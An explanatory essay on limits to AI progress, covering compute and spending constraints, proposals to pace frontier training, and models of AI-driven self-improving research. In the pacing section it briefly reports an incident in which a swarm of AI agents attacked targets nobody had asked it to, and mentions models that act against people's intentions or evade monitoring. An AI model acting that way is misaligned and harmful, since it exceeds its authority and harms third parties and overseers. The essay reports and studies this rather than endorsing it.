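| 3.2 times | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |

The world's total investment, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of its output. If AI spending grew 2.4-fold a year, it would equal that entire sum in less than four years. Even if it started at 0.1 per cent of output, every date in that row would be only 2.6 years later.

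Investors would presumably stop long before then unless they were earning their money back from AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, estimates that AI companies' revenue is growing about tenfold a year, which would justify a lot of building. But revenue can't outgrow the world economy for long either. The post projects that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. It also reports that some people at AI companies think human-level AI will arrive either during the present build-up or much later, after many years of small gains in the efficiency of models and chips.

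AI could also enlarge the economy that pays for it. Cunningham and colleagues list capital and broader economic growth among the possible limits on compute, and one of their models includes this feedback, with AI raising output and the extra output financing more chips and data. Ordinary growth would hardly help. Even if AI doubled world output, spending that grew 2.4-fold a year would use up the gain in less than ten months. To remove the limit, the economy would have to grow at something like the pace of AI investment, and an economy growing that fast would already have been transformed.

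### Chips and electricity

A single training run can't use more chips than exist. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year while the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of that capacity rises by about 36 per cent a year. Starting from 1 per cent, it would reach 100 per cent in 15 years. Making runs longer would delay this only briefly, because a run that takes several years would produce an outdated model. Growth in the largest runs must therefore eventually slow to the growth rate of the world's computing capacity, which depends on how fast manufacturers can build chip factories and improve chip designs.

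Electricity use grows more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work with each unit of energy. Suppose AI data centres draw 20 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If computing grew 3.3-fold a year, power use would grow 2.4-fold a year. In under four years it would pass 500 gigawatts, slightly more than the average consumption of the United States.

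More efficient chips, the usual reply to such forecasts, save both money and electricity. But when computing grows 3.3-fold a year, a one-off tenfold improvement in efficiency delays the limits by less than two years. For the same reason, an analyst who underestimated the available electricity by a factor of ten would be wrong about the date by less than three years.

Construction time may slow growth well before any resource runs out. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, predicted in 2025 that compute scaling would slow because of increasing lead times. A company that needs several years to build a larger data centre has to commit the money before it knows what its next models will earn, and a mistake costs more on a larger project.

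Neighbours can add to the delay. At least 20 US data-centre projects fell through in early 2026 amid local opposition. A developer turned away by one county can try another county or country, so a few cancellations don't limit how much gets built overall. But they make sites scarcer and schedules longer, and both problems get worse as more places refuse.

### Data

The 2022 "Chinchilla" findings imply that developers with more compute should enlarge the model and its training text in roughly equal proportion, so the text required grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the text required grows about 2.1-fold a year, much faster than the amount people write, and is about 1,800 times as large after a decade.

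Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a model learn more from each piece of text. The effective supply of text then grows even when the stock doesn't. The modest size of recent Claude training runs also suggests that the need for text has grown more slowly than the old trend implies.

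Developers can also make new data. They can generate synthetic text, though it is uncertain how much this can add to what people have already written. They can also build training environments, which are sets of tasks, such as repairing a program, where a computer checks the result. A model can attempt these tasks repeatedly during reinforcement learning without anyone writing out the answers.

But environments supply information slowly. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may produce many thousands of tokens before it is told whether it succeeded, which gives it at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor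 of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Environments are therefore an inefficient substitute for text, but still a useful one. Much of the progress in reasoning since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, and a few bits about how to solve a hard problem may help a model more than millions of bits about which word comes next.

The first gains from a new method can also be unusually cheap. When reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of training compute, companies could increase that amount several times over without a much larger budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute. No such slowdown had appeared in the Epoch Capabilities Index by November 2026, when leading models' scores were still rising at least as fast as before.

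### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the delay from slower compute growth using METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks an AI system can complete. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

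In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when methods stay the same. The 1 in the brackets stands for larger training runs, and λ/β, the return to research, stands for the better methods that more experiments produce. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

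Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single value of γ, about 0.45, fitted the results well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. At that value, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent. However, the trend bent slightly downwards at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

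For a realistic slowdown they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in 2025 under the headline "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem". In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth then stays at the rate projected for 2029–2030. They compare the result with a world in which the old trend never slows:

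| Length of task | Reliability | Does γ stay constant? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Yes | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | No, it falls as compute grows | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Yes | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Yes | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone four doublings beyond the slowdown arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings beyond it arrives 56 months late.

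The weakest assumption is that compute alone drives research. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing their own research on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The record since 2024 also fits the model badly. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every three and a half months, or grown tenfold a year, with no matching acceleration in compute growth. Two years at that pace lengthen the horizon about ten times more than two years at the old pace. Companies evidently advanced faster without faster growth in spending. A slowdown after 2028 can't delay any milestone they pass before then. The model is still a reasonable guide to what happens once such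 gains run out, but its dates are probably too late.

In the earlier example using Jones's equation, with λ and β at 1, a hundredfold gain in efficiency took 4.2 years if effort tripled annually and 90 years if effort froze. If effort grew by 3 per cent a year, in line with the world economy, the gain would take about 44 years. If spending stayed at a constant share of world output but cheaper computing let effort grow by 25 per cent a year, it would take about 14 years. So a limit on spending could delay the gain from a few years to a few decades, but only an outright decline in effort could prevent it.

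### Choosing to slow down

People can also deliberately slow AI progress while money and chips are still plentiful. In the most prominent call for such restraint, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, the head of Anthropic argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about summer 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers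 by studying them, he thought a slowdown made little sense. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei concedes that parts of the second are legally difficult without government support, and that compliance with the third would be hard to verify.

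Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. He also rejects the premise of inevitability: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." In his view, technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is. Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers him by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

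Neither essay proposes stopping AI development. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If governments adopted the plan in full, it would delay transformative AI but not prevent it.

### A limit based on loss

Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, which began to fall much faster at OpenAI in 2026. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as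 expecting further transformative capabilities to appear when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on loss. The first is that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives his example: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on a combined measure of capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

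His second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026): a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice anything so blatant, but subtler changes would be harder to judge because a company might have honest reasons to alter its tokenizer or training objective.

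Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

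Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to any fixed limit. This problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all companies, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove most of the distortion.

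Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults, since a flawed standard can improve over time and companies can add other limits to it. They are more concerned that, while a limit is in force, researchers would keep discovering better methods that nobody could use in a large pretraining run. If the limit ended, one company broke it, or a thief stole the methods, capability could jump back close to its old trend. They argue that a temporary delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that fewer unused methods accumulate.

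### Does competition make restraint impossible?

The usual argument against restraint is that whoever slows down loses to someone who doesn't. A company that holds back loses customers and investors, and a country that holds back may lose military power. On this view, each keeps going even if all would prefer a slower race.

This explains why restraint by one company achieves little, but it doesn't show that an agreement must fail. If everyone would rather slow down together, each only needs enough assurance that the others will comply. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic made this point in June 2026, saying a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly prove their compliance. The company offered nuclear arms control as a loose model.

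By December there were signs of willingness, at least in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, and Anthropic had discussed the pace of development with OpenAI, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and no company had yet accepted a common limit. Amodei also argues that competition can promote safety. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. That may spread inexpensive precautions, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

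China is the harder case. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international agreement. Domestic regulation would be easier to achieve, but the longer US companies held back alone, the more of their lead over China they would lose.

McCandlish's disclosure also makes international agreements harder to verify. Many proposals for such agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, which are expensive and difficult to hide. backslashN worries that if frontier models need only about 10²⁶ operations, developers may soon be able to train dangerous ones on clusters that nobody monitors. Anthropic now recommends that the rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported in California. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can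 do.

Even a lower threshold would soon be out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. To keep that capability out of reach, an agreement that limits the size of training runs would have to cover smaller and smaller computers or also slow the research that makes training more efficient.

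## Could AI that does AI research overcome diminishing returns?

AI that does AI research could overcome diminishing returns if each improvement added more research effort than the next improvement required. In most calibrations from 2026, today's AI adds too little, but changing one uncertain input reverses that result. Even AI below this threshold could greatly shorten the time needed to reach a distant level of capability.

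### The feedback loop and its threshold

Suppose researchers find a method that halves the compute a model needs. Their company can train a better model with the compute it already has, or run twice as many copies of the old one on the same chips. If those copies do AI research, research effort rises and the company finds its next method sooner. That method raises research effort again and the cycle repeats, but diminishing returns work against it by making each new method harder to find.

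In their March 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that AI-driven AI research could keep speeding up even if nobody added more chips. They estimate that the compute used to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number will soon be many millions. But if each copy needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better methods would also reduce the time each copy needs.

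In the simplest version of the loop, AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Putting A in place of R in Jones's equation, and leaving out constants, gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The return to research, r, is λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1. Progress then keeps getting faster even if outside inputs such as staff or chips don't grow. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

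Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, then four, then eight. In one case each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other only one and a half times as many:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
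|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but its difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first. In that case r is about 0.6, and ten doublings take nearly 19 years. In the second case r is about 1.7, and ten doublings take less than eight months. Efficiency in the second case would become infinite at exactly eight months, so something that the example leaves out would have to slow progress before then. Historical estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1 and are compatible with either case.

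AI can speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar condition from a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. The number measures how much each gain in capability helps later research, relative to how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. More staff or chips make progress faster without changing this number, so a steep rise in benchmark scores is not evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. AI could also have crossed it recently and still seem to be improving in the ordinary way.

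Below the threshold, the loop still weakens diminishing returns. When AI supplies the effort, efficiency follows the path it would take with frozen effort, except that β − λ replaces β in the formula. The next table shows how long a hundredfold gain takes if efficiency is tripling every year at the start and λ is 1:

| r | Research effort frozen | AI does all the research, chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
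| 0.7 | 460 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 90 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.4 | 33 years | 2.3 years |

An r of 0.7 is in the range that writers on the subject call a fizzle, but the loop still cuts the time from 460 years to 13. The inevitability premise therefore doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. Even with staff and chips frozen, it could hold on a human timescale if AI took over the research and progress hit no ceiling.

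### How fast would progress become?

Davidson and Houlden forecast the effects of this loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In this scenario, nobody adds chips after that or pauses to check safety or legal risks. They run many simulations with different values for the quantities they can't measure.

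The first of these is the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden give labour and compute equal weight. On their assumptions, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast would multiply that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. The total is below 900 (30 × 30) because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. For software progress, Davidson and Houlden estimate a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

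The second quantity is r. With chips fixed, they count only the return to research labour, which at their median is half the return to all research effort. Like Eth and Davidson, they start from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4, but they adjust it five times:

1. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.
2. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training.
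3. They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments has stopped growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers can no longer look for easy discoveries at ever larger scales.
5. They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Without the first adjustment, the final figure would be about 0.6. The evidence for that adjustment comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

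Davidson and Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of their estimate of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 60 per cent of the probability above 1, which gives their 60 per cent chance of acceleration. If their adjustments had ended at 0.8 instead of 1.2, the same method would have given 40 per cent.

Even when r is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. In the simulations, r also falls steadily towards zero as software nears its limits. Under the median assumptions, it drops below 1 after efficiency has risen roughly 70-fold, and progress slows from then on.

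The distance to those limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They add further gains from better data and from algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints, for a total of between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold. Even the lower figure far exceeds the 700-fold gain since GPT-2.

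The simulations give about a 60 per cent chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress, measured at the recent overall pace, into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing ten. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

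Most of this result comes from the immediate speed-up. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stopped accelerating, a year would bring four years of overall progress. The three-year result requires only a sixfold speed-up that holds for the year, and the assumed range gives a 60 per cent chance of a larger one. The headline forecast therefore depends more on how much 900 times the labour can do with the same chips than on whether r is above 1.

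All these probabilities also assume that AI has replaced every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 forecasting exercise that didn't. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median among superforecasters (people with exceptional prediction records) was 8 per cent.

### How strong is the loop today?

Today's AI does only part of the research, so nobody can assume that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two quantities that researchers might measure. Progress accelerates by itself if:

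return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The product of the second and third terms is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by one per cent. In the simplest loop, effort also rises by one per cent, so the product is 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

The first term is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. The third comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as an equal increase in compute.

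They have almost no evidence for the second term, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, they use a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies had found no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

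ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

Multiplying the three terms, 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, gives a loop strength of about 0.56 when the unrounded values are used. To reach the threshold of 1 and sustain itself over this period, the loop would have needed a gain of about twelvefold instead of fourfold.

Engineers self-reported the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points are only approximate.

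More importantly, a fourfold gain in engineers' output raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments take as much compute as before. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues mention this difference but don't correct for it. A higher return to research (r) could offset the correction, since Epoch AI's estimate of efficiency growth puts r at about 2.1.

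| Reported productivity gain | What it multiplies | r | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All research effort | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 times | All research effort | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1.4 times | All research effort | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 times | Labour, a third of effort | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 times | Labour, a third of effort | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | All research effort | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | Labour, a third of effort | 2.1 | 0.39 |

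Only one row passes the threshold, and it combines the highest productivity figure with a high r and no correction for compute. The productivity figure in the first row is itself generous.

The figure of 6.5 is roughly consistent with the progress of recent models. If efficiency triples in a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, it implies a rise of about 17 points, fairly close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models appeared. But the rate for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, would imply a response of about 2.3 and a threshold of 43 per cent per point instead of 15. Efficiency and compute also aren't interchangeable if the savings from better methods depend on scale.

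An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the rate over the last 4 would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on the same work, calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the calculation.

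The main calculation also omits part of the simplest loop. It includes AI researchers getting smarter, but not a company's ability to run more of them when running costs fall. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this effect and show that it could push the total above 1 even if smarter researchers alone did not. They judge the effect weak at present, because AI agents given more money to spend on a research problem soon stop finding improvements.

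### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), concluding that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He credits Cunningham and colleagues' model for his chart of the loop, but their own calibration implies that it needs to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Correcting for compute is enough to produce a gap this large. If labour is a third of research effort and r is 1, a fourfold gain in labour productivity leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold gain leaves it about 11 times too weak.

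Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which gives the same range, though they don't use it for their headline figure. Estimates from 2023 imply that raising a group of AI researchers by one ECI point is about as useful as enlarging the group by 15 to 30 per cent. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running these AI systems. If the share were 10 per cent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. To reach the threshold at an r of 1, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI.

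Naam's range therefore describes the past two years better, provided r is close to 1, but it is a weaker guide to the future. Each ECI point matters more as running AI takes a larger share of research spending, and the surge in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests that this share is rising fast. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), also gives a reason to doubt the index itself, because the research tasks that AI systems reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than their benchmark scores suggest.

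Neither estimate allows runaway growth, but they differ on how long "eventually" might be. The hundredfold gain takes 90 years when staff and chips are frozen and AI does none of the research. It takes about 14 years at Cunningham and colleagues' strength of 0.56, and 44 to 63 years at Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2.

### Revenue that buys more chips

The argument so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. In practice, better AI earns money that pays for more chips, which are used to train better models and run more experiments. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker. Such a chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would pay for as many chips as factories could make. The price of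 such work would presumably fall as the number of chips grew, so later chips would earn less than the first ones.

The economic loop can sustain acceleration even if research on methods finds nothing new, but all further progress would then have to come from more training compute. At 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in compute, each point gained would have to raise the money available for compute by about 15 per cent, the same as the threshold for research effort.

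That is plausible for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year, though Anthropic's has grown faster. Over 14 ECI points, threefold growth is about 8 per cent a point, half of what this loop would need to reach 1 on its own. Its strength of about 0.5 adds to that of the research loop, so the combined strength would already pass 1 at a company whose research loop was at 0.56.

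That sum makes the economic loop look stronger than it is. Much of the revenue growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI, and they would have added revenue even if models had stopped improving. Investors also pay for most of the companies' spending, hoping for later profits. And one company can buy chips that its rivals would otherwise have bought, which the industry as a whole can't do.

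The loop through the whole economy is extremely weak today. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. If the ECI rises by 42 points in that time, each point adds about 0.02 per cent, several hundred times too little. This loop is also slower than the one through software, because chip factories take years to build.

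Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out the general condition under which several loops that feed one another accelerate by themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues adopt it. It uses a table of everything that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data, showing how strongly one per cent more of each speeds up the growth of every other. The condition is met if the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the whole set of loops feeds back on itself, exceeds 1.

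Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can therefore sustain it together. Burtsev finds the same for companies that learn from one another. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads in the next cycle to a gain 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.5 times as large at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because each gain leads to a total gain 1.1 times as large in the next cycle. A calibration based on one company's data, like the one for Anthropic, could miss this effect.

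### Can growth become infinite?

If AI supplies the research effort in Jones's equation and r is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces this result to the assumption that feedback is continuous. Real feedback comes in cycles, because a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one.

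If each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time, capability can grow very fast but never becomes infinite. Suppose each AI system raises capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 2, capability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. If a cycle takes six months, this growth takes two years. Capability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

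Infinite growth in finite time requires infinitely many cycles in finite time, so the cycles have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. This is the same condition that separated the two walkers, with time in place of distance. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into a finite time. If the cycles shrink only as slowly as the second walker's daily distances, their total length has no limit and growth never becomes infinite. When the cycles do shrink fast enough, growth becomes infinite even if every cycle adds the same amount.

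Eth and Davidson suggested that cycles might shrink as training becomes more efficient. If a training run takes two months and better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a tenfold gain to train a more powerful model and the remaining threefold gain to finish sooner. If such gains continued, the next run would take about 20 days, the one after that a week, and so on, and all the runs after the first would together take about a month. Ord considers it highly unlikely that cycles could become arbitrarily short. He therefore expects any faster-than-exponential growth to stay finite, and to stop accelerating when cycles can't get shorter or capability nears some limit.

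The length of the cycle also limits how quickly a self-sustaining loop can grow. In Burtsev's equations, a reproduction number of 1.5 multiplies an extra gain by at most 1.5 per cycle, however many researchers and chips a company has. With a six-month cycle, that is at most a factor of 2.25 a year. A minimum cycle length would give people more time to notice an acceleration and respond, but it wouldn't keep AI below the transformative level, because that level is finite.

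## What could hold back research done by AI?

A company could run a million copies of its best model as researchers, but they would have to share the chips needed to test their ideas. These AI researchers might also find methods that only help in larger training runs, have to wait for people to do the tasks they can't, or run out of the kinds of improvement they can find. All of this could weaken the feedback loop, though much of it would only delay progress.

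### Can thinking replace experiments?

A shortage of chips matters less if careful thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one eventually limits the result. The earlier correction for compute, in which four times as much labour raised research effort only 1.6-fold, assumed that σ is exactly 1.

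Suppose labour (L) and compute for experiments (E) have equal weight. For any σ other than 1, the standard formula is:

research effort = (½ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In the next table, effort starts at 1 and labour increases while the chips stay fixed. The last column uses the familiar example in which efficiency starts out tripling every year and λ and β are both 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Time for a hundredfold gain in efficiency, with unlimited labour |
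|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 45 years |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No minimum |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | No minimum |

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much AI researchers can speed up progress on the same chips, but the limit may be high. At a σ of 0.8, they could still make progress 16 times as fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is above 1, the return to research, r, only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a third of the weight, r has to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, growth can't become explosive unless β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an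 explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the companies' choices show how readily they replaced one with the other. They shifted strongly towards compute, giving an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are easy substitutes.

A second version of the calculation gives the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, because a finding about small models may not hold for large ones. Models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if nothing else could replace them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but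 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

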